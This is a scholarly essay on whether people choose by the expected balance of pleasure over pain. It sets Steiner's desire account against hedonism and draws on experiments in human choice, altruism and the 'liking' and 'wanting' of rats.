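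His main reason is that desires have particular objects, as Butler had argued. If a hungry man simply wanted a certain quantity of pleasure, an equally pleasant walk would do instead of a meal. He would also lose interest in the meal as soon as he saw that getting it would cause him more pain than the meal would give him pleasure. The comparison with the walk is not quite fair, because the man is still hungry while he walks, and a defender of the balance account will count the pain of hunger too. We can fix the example, as we did with the smoker's lozenge, by giving him a pill for the hunger pangs and asking whether he would still prefer dinner to the walk.

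If he would, this shows that he wants dinner in particular, but not how he decides what to do. Someone may want a dozen things, each for its own sake, and still choose between them by asking which will bring the most net pleasure. Steiner also has to show that the strength of a desire doesn't simply depend on how much pleasure the person expects.

Steiner's example of the apples doesn't show this. A seller who wants to clear his stock makes a customer take two rotten apples for every sound one. If the price is 3, getting rid of the rotten apples costs 1, and the sound apples are worth 6 to the customer, he will buy them even though most are rotten. So it would be a mistake to decide by counting apples. But the customer has weighed a benefit of 6 against a cost of 4, and if "worth 6" means the pleasure he expects from eating the sound apples, he has chosen as Bentham would predict. The example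 supports Steiner only if the apples' worth depends on how much the customer wants them, whatever pleasure he expects, which is the point in dispute.

Steiner also appeals to persistence. Animals look for food until they die of hunger, and people struggle on through misery until they believe, rightly or wrongly, that everything worth striving for is out of reach. The balance account can explain much of this. An animal is just as hungry whether it keeps looking or stops, but it may find food if it keeps looking. The account requires only that an agent choose the better prospect, even if both are bad.

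However, the two accounts differ on why people stop. On Steiner's account, people give up when the difficulties have worn down their desire or they have lost hope of reaching the goal, whereas on the balance account they give up when they expect a better total from some alternative. To tell these accounts apart, we need a person who still expects to reach her goal, expects the whole undertaking to hurt more than it pleases, and could easily do something painless instead.

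### The view from the mountain

Steiner's example of a mountain climb comes close to this. Steiner says that a passionate lover of beautiful views asks himself whether his desire for the view from the top will still be strong enough once he has overcome the difficulties. He never directly weighs the pleasure of the view against the pain of the ascent and descent. Steiner gives no figures, but invented ones make the difference clear.

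Suppose a climber expects a pleasure of 6 from the view and a pain of 9 from going up and coming down. Staying at home counts as 0. On the balance account, she works out

6 − 9 = −3

and stays at home. On the desire account, what matters is how much she wants to see the view. Suppose that her desire has a strength of 10 and that the hardship of the climb would reduce it by 7. Then

10 − 7 = 3

and she goes, because some desire is left. The number she subtracts is 7 and not 9 because Steiner is concerned with how far the pain weakens the desire, which need not equal the amount of pain. An experienced climber might expect to suffer just as much and be less discouraged by it.

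The accounts can also conflict in the opposite case, when expected pleasure is high and desire is weak. Her brother expects to enjoy the view twice as much as she does, but he doesn't much want to go.

| | Pleasure expected | Pain expected | Balance | Strength of desire | Reduced by | Desire left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climber | 6 | 9 | −3 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Brother | 12 | 9 | +3 | 5 | 7 | none |

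On the balance account, he climbs the mountain and she stays at home, and on the desire account it is the other way round. Most of us have probably been in both positions, turning down outings we were fairly sure we would enjoy and setting off on others while dreading most of the day.

These figures apply to the climber's decision to set out. Suppose she is now near the summit, with 5 units of pain behind her and 4 still to come, 3 of them on the descent, which she faces whether or not she reaches the top. Going on adds only 1 unit of pain and brings 6 of pleasure, so she should go on according to the balance account as well. Pressing on through hardship is therefore weak evidence for the desire account, since the worst may already be over, and the decision to set out is better evidence.

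The mountain example also allows a fairer version of the comparison between the walk and the meal, because the climber has no hunger to confuse it. Suppose a film of the same view would give her a pleasure of 6 and no pain. On the balance account, she ought to prefer the film, at +6, to the climb, at −3. But if she wants to see the view itself, the film does not satisfy that desire.

As proof, Steiner points out that people prize a pleasure more when they have endured pain to get it. He measures the value of a pleasure as the pleasure divided by the desire for it. If a man is hungry enough for two pieces of bread and gets only one, the pleasure has half the value it would have had if the one piece had satisfied his hunger. Hardship weakens desire, so the value of the same pleasure rises. With the climber's figures, it rises from 6/10 (0.6) to 6/3 (2). But Steiner also says that pleasure in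 excess of desire turns into displeasure unless the desire grows with it, so by his own rule the tired climber might find the view too much for her. The fraction also measures how much people prize a pleasure when they get it, which doesn't explain how they decided to pursue it.

### Calling the desire a pleasure

A defender of the balance account can accept the mountain story and rename its quantities. He may say that the climber's desire has a strength of 10 because she really expects a pleasure of 10, and that the hardship takes away 7 because she expects a pain of 7. That leaves a balance of +3, so she goes.

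This works for every possible choice, because Steiner's rule is also a subtraction. If D is the strength of the desire and H is the amount by which the hardship reduces it, the desire account says that a person acts when D − H is greater than zero. If D is instead called "expected pleasure" and H "expected pain", the rule becomes the balance account and gives the same result in every case, so nobody could tell the two accounts apart by watching what people do. The brother's case is just as easy to redescribe, by saying that he can't really have expected a pleasure of 12 if he stayed at home.

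A more serious version of the objection is that the original figures left out some of the climber's pleasures. She may look forward to the trip for weeks, feel proud at the summit and enjoy telling her friends about it. If these pleasures come to 4, her total is 6 + 4 − 9 = +1, and she should go after all. Steiner would find it hard to exclude them, because he insists that striving is enjoyable in itself and that any account of life should include the pleasure of desiring. But anyone who adds the 4 needs evidence for it other than the fact that she went.

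The renaming therefore leaves the balance account without content, just as defining "pleasant" as whatever attracts the will would do. To test the two accounts against each other, we might ask many climbers, some weeks ahead, how enjoyable and how unpleasant they expect the day as a whole to be, and how much they would pay for a permit. If climbers with the same expectations differ in what they would pay, and those who would pay more are more likely to turn up on the morning, something besides the expected balance is influencing them. If the expectations predict who turns up and the price does not improve the prediction, the balance account has passed the test. Steiner had no such measurements and relied on readers recognising themselves in the lover of views. Laboratory researchers have since found ways to measure an animal's pleasure reactions separately from its efforts to get food.

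### How much Steiner concedes

Steiner allows that the balance of pleasure decides some choices, when we don't care which object we get. After a day's work, a man who wants only to be amused may ask whether a game or light conversation will give him the greater surplus of pleasure, and he will drop either one if it becomes more unpleasant than pleasant. Steiner also mentions buying a toy for a child, where we consider what will make the child happiest. This case differs because the buyer is weighing someone else's pleasure and may be acting from an ultimate desire for the child's happiness.

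In all other cases, he says, we do not decide "exclusively" on the balance of pleasure. The word "exclusively" leaves room for expected pleasure to have some influence on nearly every choice. His concession about amusement may also cover many everyday choices, such as which film to watch or what to order in a restaurant. The desire account can accommodate these as cases where the person's strongest desire is for pleasure itself.

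His other concession is more damaging. He says that the will aims at the pleasure that remains once the pain is over, though not at a surplus of pleasure. For the climber this would be the full 6 units at the summit, so she seems to want pleasure after all, without subtracting the pain. Elsewhere Steiner writes that people strive for concrete objects rather than abstract happiness, and that a mature person does not aim at pleasure. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that a person wants his moral ideals because realising them is his highest pleasure. On one reading, he is a motivational hedonist who thinks that each desire is for a particular kind of pleasure. On another, he thinks that people want the object itself and that pleasure is a sign that they have got it. On the first reading, his argument refutes only the balance account, even if it succeeds.

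The phrase about the pleasure that remains also suits the mountain better than other cases, because the climber does most of her suffering before she sees the view. A drinker has his pleasure first and his hangover afterwards, and Hartmann thought the hangover was always worse. The drinker cannot be aiming at pleasure that remains when the pain is over. But he may still want the drink more than he fears the hangover, so the comparison between pain and the strength of desire still applies to him.

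One critic told Steiner that a philosopher's job is to weigh pleasure against pain, which animals and most people neglect to do. Steiner answered in 1918 that the critic had missed his point that morality depends on a will guided by a person's own thinking. A simpler answer is that the critic had changed the subject from how people choose to how they should choose. Fox similarly observes, in discussing pessimism, that a person may judge her attachment to life irrational and remain deeply attached to it.

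Hartmann agreed with more of this than Steiner's criticism suggests. He held that reason can suppress a desire only by arousing an opposite one. An ambitious man who realises that the people he wants to impress are fools may stop caring about their praise, but only because a contrary desire has formed. In the same way, Hartmann expected the knowledge that life contains more pain than pleasure to have no effect until it had grown, over many generations, into a longing for peace stronger than the will to live. But he also believed that everything alive strives for happiness, and that people would come to want painlessness once they understood that it was the most they could get. Steiner thought they would go on wanting what they had wanted before, for as long as they could bear the pain involved.

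## Do people choose what they expect to enjoy most?

Steiner and Hartmann relied only on their own experience and their readers'. Psychologists and economists have since asked people what they expect to feel, recorded what they actually feel, and observed what they choose. Economists call the goodness of an outcome its utility, but Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) point out in *Back to Bentham?* that the word has several meanings.

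Suppose a man spends a week camping and is cold and bored for most of it. The sum of what he feels from moment to moment is his *experienced utility*. A month later he remembers the week as a good holiday, and this is its *remembered utility*. When a friend suggests going again, he expects to have fun, and this is the *predicted utility* of the second trip. The weight he gives the second trip when deciding whether to go is its *decision utility*, which economists infer from what he chooses.

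Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin illustrate the difference with a patient who has severe amnesia and owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is as likely to use one toaster as the other. The toasters have the same decision utility but very different experienced utilities. This doesn't count against the balance account, which links *predicted* utility to *decision* utility, because the patient expects the same from both toasters. To refute the account, we need people who choose the option they expect to enjoy less.

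### Choosing from memory

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, compared experienced utility with decision utility. They asked 32 male students to put each hand in painfully cold water, one hand per trial. In the short trial, the hand stayed in 14°C water for 60 seconds. The long trial began the same way, but the hand then stayed in for another 30 seconds while the experimenters secretly warmed the water by about one degree, which still hurt but usually hurt less. Half the students had the short trial first. After both trials, the experimenters asked each student which one he would rather repeat.

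Of the 32 students, 22 (69 per cent) chose the long trial, although it contained all the pain of the short one and more. Someone who wanted to minimise their pain would have chosen the short one. In a second group, who did not have to report their pain during the trials, 24 of 37 chose the long one.

The students recorded their pain throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. For the 21 who felt a clear improvement when the water warmed, the average was 8.5 after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90. If the pain fell steadily between those points, the last half-minute added

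30 × (8.5 + 4.4)/2 ≈ 194

units of pain, counting one point on the scale for one second as a unit. But people seem to judge a past episode mainly by its worst moment and its last, a pattern known as the peak-end rule. If the pain was worst at 60 seconds, the average of peak and end is 8.5 for the short trial and (8.5 + 4.4)/2 = 6.45 for the long one. By that measure the long trial was better, and 17 of these 21 students chose it. The other eleven, who felt little or no improvement, split six to five in favour of the short trial.

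The students did not enjoy the pain, and all of them pulled their hands out as soon as they were allowed to. Most of them wrongly said afterwards that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall. So they chose the trial they remembered as less unpleasant, and presumably expected it to be less unpleasant the next time. This fits the balance account if "anticipated net pleasure" means whatever overall estimate the person has in mind.

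The students' choice does not fit Bentham's description of how people ought to reach that estimate, because his procedure counts duration as well as intensity. Most of the students could say correctly which trial had lasted longer, but this had almost no influence on their choice. In other experiments that Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin describe, people who saw the pain ratings of a long and a short trial side by side almost always chose the short one. It seems that people can take duration into account when a comparison draws attention to it, but often don't when they choose from memory.

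Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same effect in a study of 682 patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. For half of the patients, chosen at random, the doctors left the tube in place for about a minute after they had finished, which was only mildly uncomfortable. These patients remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant than the others did. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Balca Alaybek and colleagues also found support for the peak-end rule, but the average feeling over a whole episode predicted people's later judgements about equally well. Neither the peak-end rule nor the average takes account of how long the episode lasted.

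### Mistaken forecasts

Another line of research compares predicted with experienced utility. Kahneman and Jackie Snell asked people to predict how their liking for an ice cream, a low-fat yoghurt or a piece of music would change over a week of having it repeatedly, and found that they could not. Most people are also surprised to learn that paraplegics are not always miserable and that lottery winners are not especially happy. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin suggest that people judge a long-lasting condition by imagining the change that brings it about, such as the accident that causes paraplegia, rather than ordinary life years later.

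People tend to overestimate how strongly and how long an event will affect their feelings, which the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert call the "impact bias". In one study, Gilbert, Wilson and their colleagues asked junior professors how happy they would be in the years after being granted or refused a permanent post. The professors expected the decision to make a large difference to their happiness for several years. But among others who had already had the decision, those who got the post and those who didn't differed only slightly in the happiness they reported.

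Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that the method exaggerates some of these errors. Researchers often ask people how they will feel about an event, then later ask how they feel in general, when they may not be thinking about the event. People may predict their feelings about the event better than this comparison suggests.

Even if people forecast their feelings as badly as Wilson and Gilbert believe, this does not refute the balance account, just as the scalding shower did not refute Bentham's principle. A professor might give up her weekends to get a permanent post because she expects it to make her content for ten years. If the contentment lasts only three months, she still chose what looked best to her at the time.

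We could still use forecasting errors as a test by correcting them and watching what people do next. Suppose the professor reads the research, believes it, and now expects the post to make little difference to how she feels. On the balance account, she should care much less about getting it. If she works just as hard as before, her forecast was probably not why she was working hard.

### The shock button

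Some people choose to repeat an unpleasant experience after saying they don't want it again. Wilson et al. (2014) gave students a mild electric shock and asked whether they would pay part of an imagined five dollars to avoid another. The students then each sat alone for 15 minutes, without a phone or book, and tried to entertain themselves by thinking. A button in the room delivered the same shock, and the experimenters made clear that pressing it was optional.

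Of the 42 students who had said they would pay to avoid the shock, 18 gave themselves at least one. These were 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women. The researchers left one man, who pressed the button 190 times, out of the average. *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, a later paper on the same behaviour, reports that 25 of all 55 students shocked themselves.

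Wilson and his colleagues concluded that many students found being alone with their thoughts so unpleasant that it drove them to press the button. If so, the experiment is consistent with the balance account. The students had said they would pay to avoid a shock on its own, but not that they would prefer fifteen minutes of boredom to a shock. If a shock seemed likely to relieve the boredom, pressing the button may have offered the better overall balance of pleasure and displeasure.

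However, the data give only weak support to this explanation. Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, reanalysed the data and found that the students had on average rated the thinking period as "somewhat enjoyable". Those who shocked themselves enjoyed the period about as much as those who didn't. The shock was only slightly unpleasant, averaging 4.12 on a nine-point scale on which 5 was neutral. When the experimenters asked the 18 students why they had pressed the button, 14 mentioned some form of curiosity about the shock and only four mentioned boredom. Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014), in *Would you fund this movie?*, replied that they too had expected people to enjoy thinking and had been surprised by the results.

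Curiosity fits the desire account better. A student who wants to know whether the second shock feels like the first may press the button without expecting to enjoy the answer. But a hedonist can say that unsatisfied curiosity is uncomfortable, or that finding out is a small pleasure. We can't tell from the data, because the experimenters did not ask students just before they pressed the button whether they expected it to make them feel better or worse. A second button that played a harmless tone would at least help separate boredom from curiosity about the shock, since a student who only wanted a break from thinking could press that one.

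### Why climb a mountain more than once?

Mountaineers endure much worse than a mild shock, for weeks at a time. The economist George Loewenstein discussed them in a 1999 article as a challenge to theories of utility. He drew on the memoirs of climbers and polar explorers, and described serious expeditions as mostly cold, exhaustion, fear and tedium, with a real chance of frostbite or death. The pleasure at the summit is often brief, if it comes at all.

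Loewenstein thought that people also keep climbing to prove to themselves and others what sort of people they are, to finish what they have started, to master a difficult skill, and to find meaning in their lives. All of these are possible objects of desire in Steiner's sense, and none is obviously a feeling. But a hedonist will again count the pleasures of pride and of telling the story.

Loewenstein also observed that climbers tend to forget how miserable they were. If people judge a past expedition mainly by its best and last moments, they may remember a month of misery that ended in triumph as very good. A climber who signs up again might then be choosing by predicted utility after all, but with a forecast that omits most of the misery.

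This explanation works less well for someone who remembers the misery accurately and goes back anyway. The memoirs suggest that some people do this, but the writers wrote them afterwards, and people who write books about their expeditions may not be typical.

### Helping when it is easy to leave

Loewenstein's climbers suffer for their own goals. In an experiment published in 1981, Daniel Batson and his colleagues gave people the chance to suffer in place of a stranger, to find out whether people who help someone in distress are trying to relieve that person's distress or their own.

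Forty-four female students each watched what appeared to be a closed-circuit broadcast of a young woman called Elaine receiving electric shocks in a study of how people work under unpleasant conditions. Elaine was an actress on videotape, and the shocks were fake. After two of the planned ten rounds, she seemed to be suffering badly, and the experimenter asked each student whether she would be willing to take Elaine's place.

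The experimenters varied two things. Some students knew they could leave after the second round whatever they decided, while others would have to watch the remaining rounds if they refused to help. The experimenters also told some students that Elaine's values and interests were much like their own, and told others that she was very different from them. They expected the students who thought Elaine was similar to be more concerned about her. The table shows what proportion of each group offered to trade places.

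| | Could leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar | 91% | 82% |

Most of the students who thought Elaine was different from them left when they could. This is what we would expect if they only wanted to end their own discomfort, since leaving would do that as well as helping. They behaved like Duncker's man who tightens his belt to quiet the pangs of hunger. Most of the students who thought she was similar to them offered to help even when they could leave. Leaving would have spared them the sight of Elaine's suffering without ending it.

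Each group had only eleven students, so the percentages are imprecise. The difference between 91 and 82 per cent is a single student. But in the groups that could leave easily, the difference between 18 and 91 per cent is too large to attribute to chance.

The simplest hedonist reply is that a student who leaves the room may still think about Elaine on the way home. To test this, Eric Stocks and colleagues (2009) led some participants to expect that they would soon forget a person in need and others to expect that they would remember. Participants who felt strong concern for the person tended to help in either case, which is hard to explain if they were trying to escape an unpleasant memory.

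Another reply is that people who feel concern for someone also feel sad, and that helping cheers them up. Robert Cialdini and colleagues found support for this in 1987. They gave participants a placebo and told some of them that it would keep their mood from changing for a while, so helping could not improve it. Among participants who felt concern for a person in need, those who believed the claim helped less. Batson and his colleagues then found that participants who felt concern still helped when they expected something else to lift their mood. The two sets of results support different conclusions, and both came from small samples.

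The hedonist can also say that people look forward to the pleasure of having helped. Batson and his colleagues tested this in 1988 by telling some people that the person they were worried about no longer needed their help. Those who felt concern were about as pleased at this news as when they had provided the help themselves. If they had been after the pleasure of having helped, they should have been disappointed.

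Later researchers have often tried to raise or lower concern by telling participants to imagine how a suffering person feels or to stay objective. In a 2020 meta-analysis, William McAuliffe and colleagues found that instructions to stay objective reduced concern, but instructions to imagine the person's feelings did not clearly raise it compared with giving no instructions. This suggests that many people feel concern without being prompted, so some experiments may have compared ordinary concern with suppressed concern. It remains unclear from this finding whether Batson's result about escape would hold up in a large modern sample.

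Each experiment removed one of the easier ways for people to feel better without helping, and those who felt concern usually still helped. This is some evidence for an ultimate desire for another person's welfare, though it comes from rather few participants and largely from one research group. It also doesn't rule out the possibility Stich left open, that a hedonist helps because she believes nothing else will ever spare her the pain.

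### Expected happiness and stated choice

Batson changed what people could gain by leaving, but he did not ask them which option they expected to enjoy more. The most direct test of the balance account asks people both how happy they would be with each of two options and which one they would choose. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) did this in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* with 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a national telephone survey and 633 students at Cornell University. For comparison, they asked some people only one of the two questions. One of their 13 scenarios offers a choice between a job that pays $80,000 a year and allows seven and a half hours of sleep and a job that pays $140,000 and allows six.

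On average, 83 per cent of the time, people said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier. Choosing at random would do so about 50 per cent of the time. Carelessness seems unlikely to explain all of the remaining 17 per cent, because careless answers should go in both directions about equally often. In the Denver version of the sleep question, 12 per cent thought they would be happier with more sleep but chose the money, and only 1 per cent did the reverse. Among the Cornell students, the figures were 23 per cent and 1 per cent. In all seven scenarios that involved giving up money for something else, people favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness.

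The researchers also asked the students to compare the options on eleven other aspects of life. Expected happiness was by far the best single predictor of the students' choices. It accounted for 38 per cent of the variation on its own, compared with 21 per cent for the other eleven aspects combined and 41 per cent for all twelve. Among students who expected the same happiness from an option, those who thought it would give them more sense of purpose, more control over their lives, a happier family or higher social status were more likely to choose it.

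Purpose, control, family and status still influenced choice after Benjamin and colleagues corrected for random error in the survey answers, and if anything their influence grew. They made the correction by giving 230 students the survey twice and using the differences between their answers. This weakens one possible defence of the balance account, that these aspects only make up for the happiness question being a poor measure of anticipated pleasure. The researchers also compared several ways of asking about happiness. In Denver, answers about satisfaction with life disagreed with choice in 11 per cent of cases, and answers about feeling happier during a typical week disagreed in 17 per cent. The higher figure counts against the balance account, because the second question is closer to what Bentham had in mind.

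Weakness of will does not explain the results either. The researchers asked many of the participants which option they would *want* themselves to choose, and in 28 per cent of cases the answer differed from what they thought they would choose. Leaving out those cases barely changed the main findings. Only 7 per cent of the students said that any mismatch between their happiness and their choice had been a mistake.

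Some mismatches may come from the survey itself, since people who see two similar questions in a row may assume they should give different answers. When separate groups answered the two questions, the gap between the proportion who chose an option and the proportion who expected it to make them happier shrank from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4. All the choices were also hypothetical, so we don't know how many people would really take the job with less sleep.

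Both accounts predict a high rate of agreement, such as the 83 per cent found here, because people tend to expect to enjoy what they want. The rate may be even higher in ordinary life, since the researchers wrote some of the scenarios specifically to set happiness against other considerations.

The rate of agreement between choice and expected happiness also depends on the size of the reward. In one scenario, some Denver patients chose between an easier life and a harder one that leaves a lasting legacy, at each of three levels of income. About 12 per cent chose against their expected happiness at any one level, but 22 per cent of those who answered consistently did so at one or more levels, so a person may choose what she expects to make her happier at one income but not at another.

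Expected happiness predicted choice best when little else was at stake. When the students chose between a free apple and a free orange, only 5 per cent of those who expected one to make them happier chose the other. Expected happiness predicted choice much less well for the kinds of decision that students had listed as important. When they were asked to choose between a career that followed their interests and a more practical one, 38 per cent chose the one they expected to make them less happy.

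## Can an animal want what it does not like?

People can say which job or piece of fruit they expect to enjoy more, so researchers can compare their expectations with their choices. Rats can't tell us what they expect to enjoy, but we can observe how a rat reacts to a taste and, separately, how hard the rat works to get it. Much of this research comes from Kent Berridge's laboratory at the University of Michigan. He puts "liking" and "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish what he measures from conscious pleasure and conscious desire.

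### Measuring "liking" and "wanting"

Newborn babies lick their lips when they taste something sweet, and gape and shake their heads when they taste something bitter. Apes, monkeys and rats react in similar ways. To measure "liking", Berridge and his colleagues put a small amount of a solution directly into a rat's mouth and record these reactions, so the rat tastes it whether or not it would have made any effort to get it.

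Researchers measure "wanting" by observing whether a rat approaches something and how hard it works to get it. They also observe how it responds to cues, such as a sound or a metal lever that appears just before food arrives. Many rats go to the lever and nibble it, although this earns them nothing, and some will work just to hear the sound. Berridge calls this pull incentive salience.

Berridge (2018) recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that he once thought "liking" and "wanting" always went together. In the 1980s most neuroscientists believed that dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between neurons, produced the pleasure of food and drugs. Animals on dopamine-blocking drugs gradually stop working for food, much as they do when the food stops coming. The neuroscientist Roy Wise took this to mean that the animals no longer enjoyed the food. Berridge's group therefore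 expected such drugs to reduce rats' "liking" for sugar, but found that they did not.

The group then used a toxin to destroy nearly all of the rats' dopamine connections. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Terry Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reports that the rats lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the brain regions concerned. They never ate or drank of their own accord, yet they reacted normally to sugar in their mouths. They could also be taught to dislike a sweet taste and would then gape at it, so their reactions were not fixed reflexes. In other experiments, electrical stimulation that releases dopamine made rats much keener to eat without increasing their "liking" for the food.

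A rat might make these faces without feeling anything. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux argues that science can't determine whether animals have feelings, and Berridge replies that we can't be certain about other people's feelings either. But people can report theirs, and when researchers reduced dopamine in volunteers, the volunteers said they wanted food, cocaine or heroin less but liked it just as much. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, give milkshakes normal ratings even when they are apathetic about getting them.

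### The shock rod

These results show that an animal can "like" something without seeking it. In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) found what looks like the reverse, an animal seeking something it does not "like". They used a virus to put a light-sensitive protein into neurons of the central amygdala, a region deep in the brain that responds to both rewards and threats. Laser light from an implanted optical fibre then made those neurons fire. Control rats had the same operation and laser, but their virus lacked the protein, so the light had no effect.

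A 9-centimetre electrified metal rod stuck out from the wall of the rats' chamber. Whenever a rat came within 2 centimetres of it, the laser switched on, and if the rat touched the rod it got a shock. Control rats touched it once or twice and then stayed as far away as they could. They often kicked bedding towards it, as rats do to bury a threat. The stimulated rats averaged five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They flinched at each shock but came back within seconds or minutes, and about two-thirds of them chewed the rod.

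Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the experiment to find which neurons were responsible. In one group the laser stimulated all types of neuron in the central amygdala, and in another only neurons with D1 receptors, one of the two main types of dopamine receptor. Both groups took about 14 shocks per 20-minute session over the first three days, while the controls took about 1.75. The gap might have been larger if the experimenters had not removed any rat that reached 20 shocks. Stimulating neurons with D2 receptors, or neurons that release a stress-related chemical, did not attract rats to the rod.

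On the fourth day the experimenters turned off the laser but left the rod electrified. Shocks fell to 3 per session (22 per cent of the earlier level) in the group with general stimulation and to about 2 (under 15 per cent) in the D1 group. They rose to about 11 in both groups on the fifth day, when the laser was on again. The attraction therefore depended largely on the stimulation and was not a lasting habit.

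In another test, the researchers hid the rod behind an opaque barrier about the size of a shoebox. A rat had to climb over the barrier to reach the rod, and after each shock the experimenter put the rat back on the safe side. The researchers also tested a harmless copy of the rod. The table gives the average results per session.

| | Controls | All neuron types | D1 neurons only |
|---|---|---|---|
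| Shocks from the live rod, days 1–3 | 1.8 | 13.9 | 14.5 |
| Barrier crossings that ended in a shock | 1.4 | 12.4 | 9.9 |
| Touches of the harmless rod, laser on | 25.8 | 18.3 | 19.8 |
| Touches of the harmless rod, laser off | 24.0 | 18.0 | 19.0 |

Control rats climbed over the barrier about seven times a session, but usually left the rod alone once they had crossed.

### Was the laser itself pleasant?

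The rats may have put up with the shocks because they enjoyed the laser, which is the choice Bentham would predict. To test this, both teams let rats turn on the laser without any rod or shock, by touching a metal spout or poking their noses into a hole. The 2020 study tested 29 rats this way, including some from a related experiment with sugar and cocaine, and only 7 turned on the laser reliably. Within the shock-rod group, the rats that worked for the laser had been no more drawn to the rod than those that did not.

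In 2025, 7 of the 19 rats tested from the general-stimulation group would not work for the laser at all. Those 7 had still taken about 14 shocks a session, compared with about 17 for the other 12. In the D1 group, there was a similar gap in shocks taken between the 12 rats that worked for the laser and the 4 that did not.

The rats could have got the laser without pain by staying within 2 centimetres of the shock rod without touching it. They spent more than a third of each session that close, but none of them used this to avoid the shocks. The harmless rod also delivered the laser without pain, and in both studies the stimulated rats touched it no more often than the controls did.

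The rats therefore probably did not seek the rod only for the laser, though the laser may still have had some appeal. In the D1 group, rats that worked for the laser crossed the barrier and took a shock about 12 times, compared with about 6 times for rats that did not work for it. That difference may be due to chance, but the smaller group had only four rats, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

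Nguyen and Berridge use the harmless rod to argue for a stronger conclusion, that the shocks made the live rod more attractive. The counts in the table have another possible explanation. Every group touched the harmless rod about 18 times or more, presumably out of curiosity. Perhaps the laser only stopped the shocks from deterring the rats, so they explored the live rod almost as much as they would have explored a safe one. But that would not easily explain why the stimulated rats in the 2020 study chewed the live rod and never the harmless one.

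The laser does not seem to make rats fearless or numb to pain either. When Warlow and colleagues paired it with a tone that signalled an unavoidable shock through the floor, rats froze for longer at the tone. When they paired it with sugar for some rats and cocaine for others, the rats chose the reward that came with the laser 87 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that the laser strengthens a rat's response to things that already matter to it, and that the situation determines whether the rat is attracted or afraid. The difference may arise because the rats could avoid the rod but not the shocks through the floor.

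The researchers also distinguish wanting an object that causes pain from wanting the pain itself. The rats kept sniffing at the rod and sometimes held back a paw, as if to avoid a shock, before they touched it. They seem to have been drawn to the rod rather than to the pain.

Whether the experiment counts against the balance account depends on what the rats expected. With the laser off on the fourth day, they still took two or three shocks, about as many as the controls took on their first day, so the fall in shocks doesn't prove that they already knew the rod would hurt. But they had taken about forty shocks by then, and it would be surprising if they had learned nothing from them. A defender of the balance account could say that the laser made them expect a pleasure from the rod that outweighed the pain. Nobody can measure such an expectation in a rat, so the experiment is strong evidence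 against "liking" as the source of the attraction and weaker evidence against anticipated pleasure.

### A cue for a disgusting taste

A natural change in the body can affect what an animal wants as suddenly as laser stimulation of its brain. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained rats to associate the appearance of a metal lever with a taste as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats found the taste disgusting and learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then made the rats short of sodium for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it, before they had tasted the salt again.

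Unlike a shock, salt becomes pleasant to a rat that needs it. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that salt normally reduced the activity of rats' dopamine neurons, but after sodium depletion it produced higher peaks than sugar had. The depleted rats licked the salty solution vigorously. The lever therefore predicted something that the rats would have "liked". The case shows that a cue can attract an animal that has no memory of pleasure from what the cue predicts, but not that an animal can want what it doesn't like. A hedonist could suppose that the rats foresaw, against all their experience of the taste, that salt would now be pleasant.

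*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes a similar experiment with sounds. One tone came before very salty water, another before sugar water and a third before nothing. The researchers recorded neurons in the rats' ventral pallidum, a region that carries signals about rewards. At first only the sugar tone made these neurons fire strongly. After a night of sodium depletion, and before the rats had tasted salt again, the salt tone made them fire at least as strongly as the sugar tone did. Their response to the other two tones did not increase.

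### Adding the state of the body to what an animal has learned

Zhang and colleagues propose a formula for how strongly a cue attracts an animal. It starts from r, the reward that the animal has learned to associate with the cue, which is negative if the experience was unpleasant. A number κ (kappa) represents the animal's bodily state. It is 1 if the state is the same as it was during learning, more than 1 if the animal now has a greater need for the reward, and between 0 and 1 if it has less. If V is the learned value of whatever comes next, and γ discounts it for the delay, the cue's pull is either

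κr + γV

or

r + log κ + γV

The researchers multiply when only the strength of the attraction changes and add when aversion turns into attraction or the reverse. When κ is 1, both versions give the ordinary learned value.

Suppose nothing of value comes after the sugar, so we can ignore γV. If the sugar has a learned reward of 1.3, a hungry rat with κ at 5 feels a pull of 1.3 × 5 = 6.5. After a large meal, κ might fall to 0.2 and the pull to 0.26.

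Multiplication doesn't work for the salt lever. If the learned reward is −1.3 and κ rises to 5, the result is −6.5, and the rat should avoid the lever more than ever. A smaller κ of 0.1 gives −0.13, which is still aversion, and no positive multiplier can make a negative number positive. But addition can, because the natural logarithm of 5 is about 1.61:

−1.3 + 1.61 = 0.31

The lever now attracts the rat.

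A negative multiplier would also change the sign, but it would reverse the animal's preferences. Suppose three salt solutions have learned rewards of −1, −2 and −3, with the strongest solution the worst. Multiplying by −1 gives 1, 2 and 3, so the most disgusting solution becomes the best. Adding 4 gives 3, 2 and 1, which preserves the order. Zhang and colleagues think addition is more realistic, since the best of several options often remains the least bad when all of them become unpleasant.

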